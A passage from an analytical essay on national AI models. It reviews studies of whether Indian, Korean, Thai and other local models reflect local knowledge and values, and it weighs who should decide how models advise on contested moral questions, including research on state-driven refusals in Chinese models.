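| Facts about the US | 92% → 87% | 82% → 74% | 69% → 70% | 69% → 59% |
| Indian etiquette, country named | 61% → 35% | 48% → 38% | 36% → 36% | 36% → 37% |
| Indian etiquette, rule stated | 78% → 64% | 64% → 42% | 39% → 41% | 39% → 39% |
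| US etiquette, rule stated | 88% → 77% | 70% → 57% | 48% → 42% | 48% → 46% |

Every model, Indian or global, did better on American facts than on Indian ones. The American questions may have been easier, so comparing related models on the same questions is more reliable. That comparison shows that Indian training added little knowledge and sometimes removed some. Gajendra's fall of 12 points is large enough to take seriously. The paper marks Sarvam-M's fall of 2 points as statistically significant, but that is less than the 2.2 points a single question is worth, and asking each question 120 times doesn't enlarge the sample of questions.

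Sarvam-M's result on etiquette looks worse. In one example, a guest in India passes the salt with only her left hand, which many Indians consider disrespectful. Sarvam-M called this acceptable, whereas Mistral's assistant called it unacceptable. But Sarvam-M also got worse when the question stated the rule, including for American etiquette, so part of the loss must be in following instructions or applying a rule, not in knowledge of India. Airavata and Gajendra scored close to the 33% expected from guessing, as did the related model Llama 2 when only the country was named, so we can learn little about Indian training from their results.

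### Help with writing

The researchers also asked 115 people in India to write short texts about a favourite food, festival and public figure, and an email asking their boss for leave. Some wrote alone, while others could accept suggestions from GPT-4o or Sarvam-M as they typed.

For foods and public figures, 92% of Sarvam-M's first suggestions weren't Indian. It suggested pizza, sushi and Oprah Winfrey, much as GPT-4o did. For festivals, it usually suggested Diwali, while GPT-4o suggested Christmas. When one participant chose India's Independence Day, Sarvam-M suggested a barbecue, as Americans have on their Independence Day.

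Telling Sarvam-M in one sentence that the user was Indian made all its first suggestions Indian, but the descriptions remained generic, with phrases such as "spices that tell a story". Essays written with Sarvam-M were slightly closer to those of people who wrote alone than essays written with GPT-4o were, scoring 0.575 compared with 0.559 on a measure of text similarity. Adding the sentence about the user raised Sarvam-M's score only to 0.578.

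This is the most realistic of the tests, and it shows that an Indian model may answer as if its user were foreign even when it is used in India. But it concerns content and style, and none of the tests included a request for advice on a personal problem.

### Why local training may have changed so little

The researchers blame the training data. They found in the developers' technical reports that nearly all the Indian models relied on instructions translated from English or on very small amounts of Indian text. The developers of Nanda, Airavata and Gajendra machine-translated English instruction sets and added a limited amount of original Hindi, such as 6,000 how-to articles. This explanation fits the results well, since translated answers can reflect foreign priorities.

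They also argue that a small amount of local text can't outweigh a pretraining corpus written mostly by Western internet users, and that adding data usually works better than clever methods. The evidence for this is weaker. Krutrim-2, which the researchers believe an Indian company pretrained from scratch, still leaned towards American answers, although its corpus may have been largely Western too. And Waight and colleagues needed only a few thousand articles to change how a Llama model described China, so content may matter more than volume. A direct test would be to fine-tune copies of one base model on equal amounts of translated and original Hindi answers, then compare the copies' responses to the same questions. The Indian study didn't run this test, so its explanation remains a hypothesis.

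The models' small size also limits the study, because a model with 7 billion weights may fail a values test by misreading the question. GPT-4o, the only leading model tested, is now several generations old. The researchers defend testing small models because companies such as Sarvam are already building much larger ones, and it is cheaper to correct faults in the prototypes first. That is a good reason to run the tests, but we still don't know how the larger models will score.

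"Indian values" may also be too broad a target. *Common to Whom?* asked people in five parts of India 515 questions about everyday life, and all five regions agreed on only 39.4% of them. Eight leading models answered 13% to 21% of the region-specific questions correctly, and they chose northern and central India too often. These questions concern customs, so they don't measure how far the regions differ in values. But the results suggest that collecting all of a model's training examples in Delhi could make it seem more local there and more foreign in Chennai.

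### National models from six countries

India might be an unusually hard case, because it has so many languages and so little text in most of them. Chae and colleagues tested ten models in the main languages of six countries. Their multiple-choice questions came mostly from sources such as citizenship tests and school exams. Fifteen native speakers, two or three per country on average, rated the models' answers to cultural questions and their continuations of well-known novels. The table compares models with GPT-4o in the language they were built for, using the raters' scores for cultural fit.

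| Model and language | Exam accuracy (GPT-4o) | Fit of answers, out of 5 (GPT-4o) | Fit of stories, out of 5 (GPT-4o) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-72B, Chinese | 85% (82%) | 3.8 (4.2) | 4.0 (4.5) |
| Mistral-123B, French | 95% (98%) | 4.8 (4.9) | 5.0 (5.0) |
| HyperClovaX, Korean | 72% (88%) | 4.3 (4.8) | 4.7 (4.3) |
| Exaone 3 7.8B, Korean | 45% (88%) | 4.0 (4.8) | 4.3 (4.3) |
| Typhoon-Llama3-8B, Thai | 46% (73%) | 3.0 (4.0) | 3.0 (4.0) |
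| Nordic-Llama3-8B, Norwegian | 61% (95%) | 1.8 (5.0) | 1.5 (4.5) |

Only the Chinese model, Qwen, beat GPT-4o on its own country's exam. Those questions came from C-Eval, a public benchmark that Qwen's developers use to evaluate their models, so Qwen may have had an advantage.

Llama 3 8B, the model on which the Thai and Nordic models were built, is a fairer comparison for these small models than GPT-4o. Both scored about one point lower than Llama on their home exam and also got lower marks from the raters for cultural fit. The models from the two larger Korean companies did better. HyperClovaX beat GPT-4o on stories, and Exaone, which is about the same size as Llama 3 8B, scored 4.0 for the fit of its answers in Korean, compared with Llama's 2.3. Both companies trained their models mainly on large amounts of Korean text, instead of adding some to a finished foreign model. This is consistent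 with the Indian researchers' emphasis on data, but the Korean companies may also have had more money and experience.

With so few raters, small differences mean little. The Thai ratings are also odd, because raters gave Llama's answers the lowest possible mark for fluency, 1.0, but 3.5 for cultural fit. Typhoon scored 3.0 on both. Its developers evidently improved the model's Thai, but its apparent loss of cultural fit may be an artifact of the ratings.

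These tests measure local knowledge rather than values in the strict sense. One exam question is about which of four festivals wasn't a major holiday in Korea's Joseon dynasty, and one prompt for the raters is about how a visitor to Thailand should avoid offensive physical contact. The six-country study therefore shows that a national label doesn't guarantee local knowledge, but it doesn't show whether the Korean or French models share the priorities of people in those countries.

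### Reasons to build that don't depend on values

A model that doesn't carry local values may still be worth having. Lu and colleagues compare buying a model with building one on several other grounds, including control over data, security of supply, cost, language and domestic skills. Singapore built SEA-LION mainly so that its own people would learn to train large models, and even a mediocre first version could achieve that.

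Buying is quicker than building and needs less expertise. A government can pay for each request, rent a private copy of a model, or let a purchased model search documents that stay on its own servers. Singapore's skills agency uses the last method to analyse 30,000 customer cases each quarter. In-house systems can also fail for ordinary reasons. New York City's legal chatbot cost more than $600,000 to build, and the city shut it down because its advice was unreliable.

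A government that buys a model depends on its supplier, which can raise prices, change the model's behaviour or withdraw it. Commercial providers often replace models within a year, and a government that has adjusted its prompts until the advice suits local users would have to test them again each time. The US Department of Defense and the Australian government both have contracts with OpenAI, but the terms of such deals are often secret, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the supplier has adapted the model to local needs.

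The next table applies this framework to separate aims. The routes are the least demanding ones that would plausibly work.

| Aim | Route | What stays outside the country's control |
|---|---|---|
| Keep citizens' data at home | A purchased model on domestic servers | Training and updates |
| Keep a service running if a supplier withdraws | An open model stored on domestic servers | Future versions |
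| Serve a neglected language | Continued pretraining of an open model | The original corpus |
| Choose all the training data, or learn to train from scratch | A new base model | The supply of chips |
| Give advice that reflects local values | Training examples about value conflicts, tested with local people | Whatever the base model already favours |

Only the fourth aim needs a new base model. The results are most encouraging for language. Raters scored Exaone's answers to Korean questions 4.3 out of 5 for fluency, compared with 1.7 for the small Llama's. But local models don't always do better. Nordic-Llama3 scored 1.3 in Norwegian, half the score of the Llama model it came from, and Typhoon scored lower in Thai than Qwen2-7B, a Chinese model of similar size. A government that only wants fluent public services should therefore check whether a newer general model is already fluent enough.

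Lu and colleagues also argue that owning a model lets an institution keep its values consistent with local norms. The Indian results show that ownership isn't enough, because Indian developers chose their own fine-tuning data and their models still leaned towards American answers or had no clear lean. But a developer with access to the weights can replace translated examples with local ones and retrain the model, which a customer who only sends requests to a foreign service can't do.

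Owning a model has little effect if nobody uses it. Lu and colleagues cite a 2025 industry report that three American companies hold 88% of the business market for access to models, and they advise governments to concentrate on services that these companies neglect. SEA-LION's developers reduced their fourth version from 70 to 27 billion weights because users in the region wanted a model that was cheaper to run. A ministry could reasonably use such a model to explain tax forms in Khmer without testing how it answers questions about family duty, but it would need to run that test before offering the model as an adviser to people with ageing parents.

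## What may a local layer change, and who decides?

Even if a national team trained a model whose answers exactly matched its public's, the team would still have to decide whether the model should act on those answers. In the daughter's case, either choice does little harm, since decent people support each arrangement for her mother. The decision matters much more when most of the public disapproves of the person asking.

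### One household, three policies

In a country where 80% of survey respondents say that homosexuality is never justifiable, a man of 24 who lives with his parents might ask a model whether to tell them he is gay. He needs to know that most people there disapprove, and the model describes local opinion accurately if it tells him so. But the survey doesn't justify acting on that opinion by advising him as though the majority were right. Respondents gave a view of homosexuality in general, not of whether an adviser should help a frightened son or shame him, and many who disapprove would want him safe.

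Any policy must also work when other people ask. Suppose the father has found out and wants his son to marry a woman.

| Policy | The son asks whether to tell his parents | The father asks how to make him marry |
|---|---|---|
| Match the majority | Tells him that he should change | Helps |
| Follow the user | Helps him with whatever he wants to do | Helps |
| Keep a shared minimum | Explains the risks and leaves the choice to him | Won't help with threats or force |

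If the model matched the whole distribution of opinion instead of the majority, it would condemn the son in four conversations out of five and support him in the fifth, which would be odd as advice. Following the user protects the son only when he is the user. A shared minimum protects him from force whether or not he is the user, but it does not settle most of the advice.

LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, describes such conflicts using the economic term "principal", meaning someone on whose behalf an agent acts. The same model can be well aligned for one principal and badly aligned for another. LaCroix separates "shareholders", who make, deploy, regulate or use a system, from "stakeholders", whom it affects. The son is both when he asks for advice, but only a stakeholder when his father asks. LaCroix expects the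 most serious failures where the two groups are distinct.

He also argues that alignment gets harder as a system does more kinds of work, in more places, for more varied people. His argument is structural rather than empirical. If it is right, a regional model has more conflicts to settle than a national one, and a tool that only explains tax forms has very few.

### A universal core

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel argues for limits that apply everywhere. He begins with John Rawls's observation that reasonable people disagree about how to live, so a system built on one moral doctrine would impose it on those who reject it. Rawls's alternative is an overlapping consensus, in which people agree on principles for one area of life but for different reasons. One person may support human rights because life is sacred, and another because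 they reduce suffering.

Gabriel accepts that a country's own principles of justice should guide AI used there, provided they have the right kind of support. He gives three reasons why these principles aren't enough. First, a practice can be oppressive even if most people in a country support it, and governing a territory doesn't give anyone the right to decide how AI is used there. Second, decent groups with different moral outlooks also conflict. Third, AI may be hard to divide by country, just as the internet kept many of its original design principles despite governments' efforts to localise it.

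Human rights are his leading candidate for the core, because writers in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions have all defended them. But he notes that rights against being harmed have wide support and leave many questions open, while rights to goods such as health care would give a model more guidance but have less support. In the household above, rights against being harmed would stop a model from helping the father beat or confine his son. They probably wouldn't settle whether the model should treat the son's relationship like a marriage, which is the kind of question countries differ on most.

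Another objection is that only some of the world has written these principles. Gabriel cites a review of 84 AI ethics codes, which found that they were converging on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. Companies had written the largest share of the codes, and Africa, Central Asia, and South and Central America were underrepresented. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) argues that shared principles are legitimate only if the people they affect had a recognised right to speak about them.

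Even a fair core would need interpreting. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (Razeghi, 2026) points to evidence that in a substantial portion of preference data, the stated principles conflict or favour neither answer. "Protect the user from harm" could mean advising the son to keep silent or helping him leave home, so two countries could adopt the same core word for word and train models that treat him quite differently.

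### The nation or the person

Supporters of national self-determination reply that any model will contain somebody's values, and that citizens have no vote on the values a foreign company chooses. A column in the Turkish newspaper Daily Sabah (2026) calls this "epistemic dependency". It argues that a country can see that it imports gas, but not that a foreign developer has chosen which sources a model relies on and which questions it declines. Its proposed remedy is Bilge, a family of Turkish models from a state research institute, and a planned model for the wider Turkic world, which would amount to a regional layer.

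The point about accountability is strong, but the step from the state to the nation is weak. According to the column, the president announced Bilge, and Turkish media expect one of its first uses to be as his personal assistant. That may be sensible, but it gives no reason to think the model will represent citizens who voted against him.

Adapting to individuals avoids the need for one national voice. *Personalisation within bounds* (Kirk et al., 2023), a conceptual paper with no experiment, proposes doing this through three tiers, where a lower tier cannot override a higher one. At the first tier, the company that provides the model must block content that is very likely to be illegal, such as terrorist material or threats of violence. At the second, that company or the one that builds the application may add its own restrictions and requirements. At the third, users choose what they want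 within those limits.

This framework would let the son and a conservative neighbour get different advice from one service. But its first tier depends on each jurisdiction's law, so it cannot replace a universal core. If the son's country prohibits favourable discussion of homosexuality, the restriction he most needs protection from could enter at the first tier, where nobody at a lower tier can change it.

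Personalisation also needs information about the user. A system that has little information may guess from similar users or from location, which brings back the national stereotype that personalisation was meant to avoid. Kirk and co-authors describe a project in which a model inferred from "I miss my mum" that the speaker values benevolence. They also warn about privacy. In this country, a stored profile that records the son's sexuality could put him in danger. He would be safer if he could state his priorities in one conversation without the service storing them.

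### Declining to take sides

A developer can also try to stay out of moral disputes. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* tells models to answer most moral questions with relevant laws, norms and cultural perspectives, without taking a stance. Its sample answer about the jirga, a council of elders in parts of Afghanistan and Pakistan, explains why communities value it and notes that some rulings conflict with human rights standards. In March 2026 OpenAI defended its general approach, saying that if a model obeyed only instructions it judged good for society, the company would be put in the position of "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

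A model can't be neutral on every question. The *Model Spec* tells models to say clearly that fundamental human rights violations, such as genocide and slavery, are wrong. Someone still has to decide whether jailing a man for his relationship counts as such a violation or as a contested question. A perfectly balanced answer may also be of little use to the son, who asked what to do.

The document also sets out who can change which rule. Three of its rules matter for local layers.

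| Rule | Who can change it |
|---|---|
| Show no preference based on protected traits | Nobody, though the rule allows exceptions that law or context requires |
| Take no stance on most moral questions | Developers and users, by explicit instruction |
| Don't avoid a topic just because it is sensitive | Developers and users, even by implication |

A company that builds on the model can tell it to argue for one side, and the *Model Spec* acknowledges that the user may not know. The limits are tighter for ChatGPT itself. In *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), OpenAI promises that localisation may change language or tone but not the substance or balance of facts. If a law forces OpenAI to leave something out, ChatGPT must state in each affected answer what kind of information is missing and why.

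A deal with the United Arab Emirates may test these promises. Albergotti (2026), in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*, reports that OpenAI is fine-tuning a version of ChatGPT for the country's government. One unnamed person who worked on it said the country hopes the chatbot will follow the monarchy's political line. OpenAI's bans on uses such as persecution and mass surveillance cover every deployment, but its promise about the balance of facts covers products it offers directly to consumers, so it might not apply to a version for officials.

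Albergotti also imagines a country that bans the promotion of LGBTQ+ content, where ChatGPT might tell someone asking about gay rights that the request breaks the law. ChatGPT would then be honest about the omission. The son would learn that he is at risk, but not what he could do about it.

### Who speaks for a country?

Survey majorities are the most convenient authority, because the data exist and every respondent counts equally. But a majority can outvote a minority on a matter that mostly concerns the minority, and questions with more than two options may have no stable majority. Suppose a country votes on the three policies for advising the son, and its people fall into three equal groups.

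| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditionalists | Match the majority | Follow the user | Shared minimum |
| Individualists | Follow the user | Shared minimum | Match the majority |
| Communitarians | Shared minimum | Match the majority | Follow the user |

Two-thirds prefer matching the majority to following the user, two-thirds prefer following the user to a shared minimum, and two-thirds prefer a shared minimum to matching the majority. Whichever policy wins, most people would prefer a different one. Gabriel cites work by Condorcet and Kenneth Arrow on such problems, which shows that every rule for combining individual rankings violates some mild condition that a reasonable rule should meet.

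Developers decide by default when nobody else does. They know what training can achieve, but people in the country can't vote them out. Governments have a better claim to decide where citizens can replace them, although even an elected government may represent only those who voted for it.

Citizens' panels are the alternative for those who want discussion before decisions. Unlike survey respondents, panel members can, for example, hear from a gay man before deciding how a model should advise gay users. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) argues that principles for balancing users' interests against society's should come from fair deliberation and have people's active support. Gabriel describes a related proposal in which the public sets a model's basic goals through debate and voting, and delegates the detailed rules.

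Random selection won't guarantee that affected groups take part. If 2% of adults belong to a minority, a random panel of 50 has a 36% chance of including none of them. The organisers would have to invite affected groups deliberately, and protect them in countries where speaking openly is dangerous. These works argue that such a process would be legitimate, but they don't show that it would produce a better national model.

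### State rules and public values

In China, the state is the authority. Rules issued in 2023 require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit content that harms the nation's image or undermines social stability. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the regulator before launch. CEIAS, a European institute that studies Asia, counted 611 registered services by November 2025.

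In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10% and 60% of the time, and the five American models between 0% and 2.8%. The models also gave some false answers. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist.

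Pan and Xu considered whether Chinese training text could explain the gap. If that text were the main cause, asking in English should have removed much of the gap, but the language of the question mattered far less than where the model came from. The gap was also much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics. The Chinese model that refused least came from a version released before the rules took effect, though one model is weak evidence. The study is observational, and Pan and Xu don't claim to have proved that regulation caused the refusals.

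*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) later examined what the restrictions protect by giving ten models the same political requests set in China, a foreign country or a fictional place. Chinese models refused substantially more often when the setting was China. They were also more likely to refuse help with organising people than with expressing an opinion, even when the gathering was peaceful and supported the government. Dislike of criticism can't explain this pattern. The pattern fits earlier research on Chinese censorship, which found that the state worries most about people's ability to act together.

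None of this measures what Chinese people want from a model, and a survey might not either, since people under repression may hide their views. On private morality, however, Haslett and colleagues compared models directly with the public. They found that Chinese models' answers on matters such as casual sex were closer to Americans' views than to Chinese people's. A government that promises a model with "our values" may therefore deliver one whose answers match state policy on protests but are far from public opinion on family life.

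Every copy and fine-tune of a model may also inherit the restrictions if they are in its weights, but not if the developer enforces them only with a filter around its own service. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* couldn't separate filters from restrictions in the weights, but it found the extra refusals about China even in models with downloadable weights. A country that builds a national layer on a Chinese base should test for these refusals.

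*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) asked models about political figures and found that the Russian systems GigaChat and YandexGPT refused very often in Russian. Some refusals occurred because a model didn't recognise the person, so the rates overstate deliberate censorship. Governments can also affect foreign models without regulating them. Waight and colleagues conclude that their results give states a stronger reason to control the media, because models learn from what the media publish.

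### Stereotypes and sameness

One worry is that national layers will turn a rough average into a rule, and there is good evidence that models can do this. Fine-tuning on survey answers can remove most of the variety in a model's answers, and people simulated by a model tend to hold the views that real participants attribute to their community. The son could hear from such a model that people like him hardly exist in his country.

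The evidence that this would divide people is much weaker. Kirk and co-authors cite research on social media, where users see fewer opposing views, and warn that personalised models could have the same effect. National layers might limit people's exposure to views from other countries while increasing conformity within each country. But developers can train a layer to report the range of local opinion, and to drop its assumptions about a user who rejects them.

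The opposite worry is that one global model will make cultures more alike. Here too, there is better evidence about models than about people. Models from different countries give similar answers to values surveys, and when Indians wrote about a favourite food, both an American and an Indian model suggested pizza and sushi. If millions of people accept such suggestions, their writing may converge. But to establish that their values had also changed, researchers would have to follow users and non-users over several years.

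National layers may not stop models from converging. If every country fine-tunes the same base on translated examples, the models could share one set of priorities and differ only in stereotyped details such as proverbs. A developer can check for this by removing the local names and sayings from each model's advice and asking people from those countries which answer came from their own country's model.
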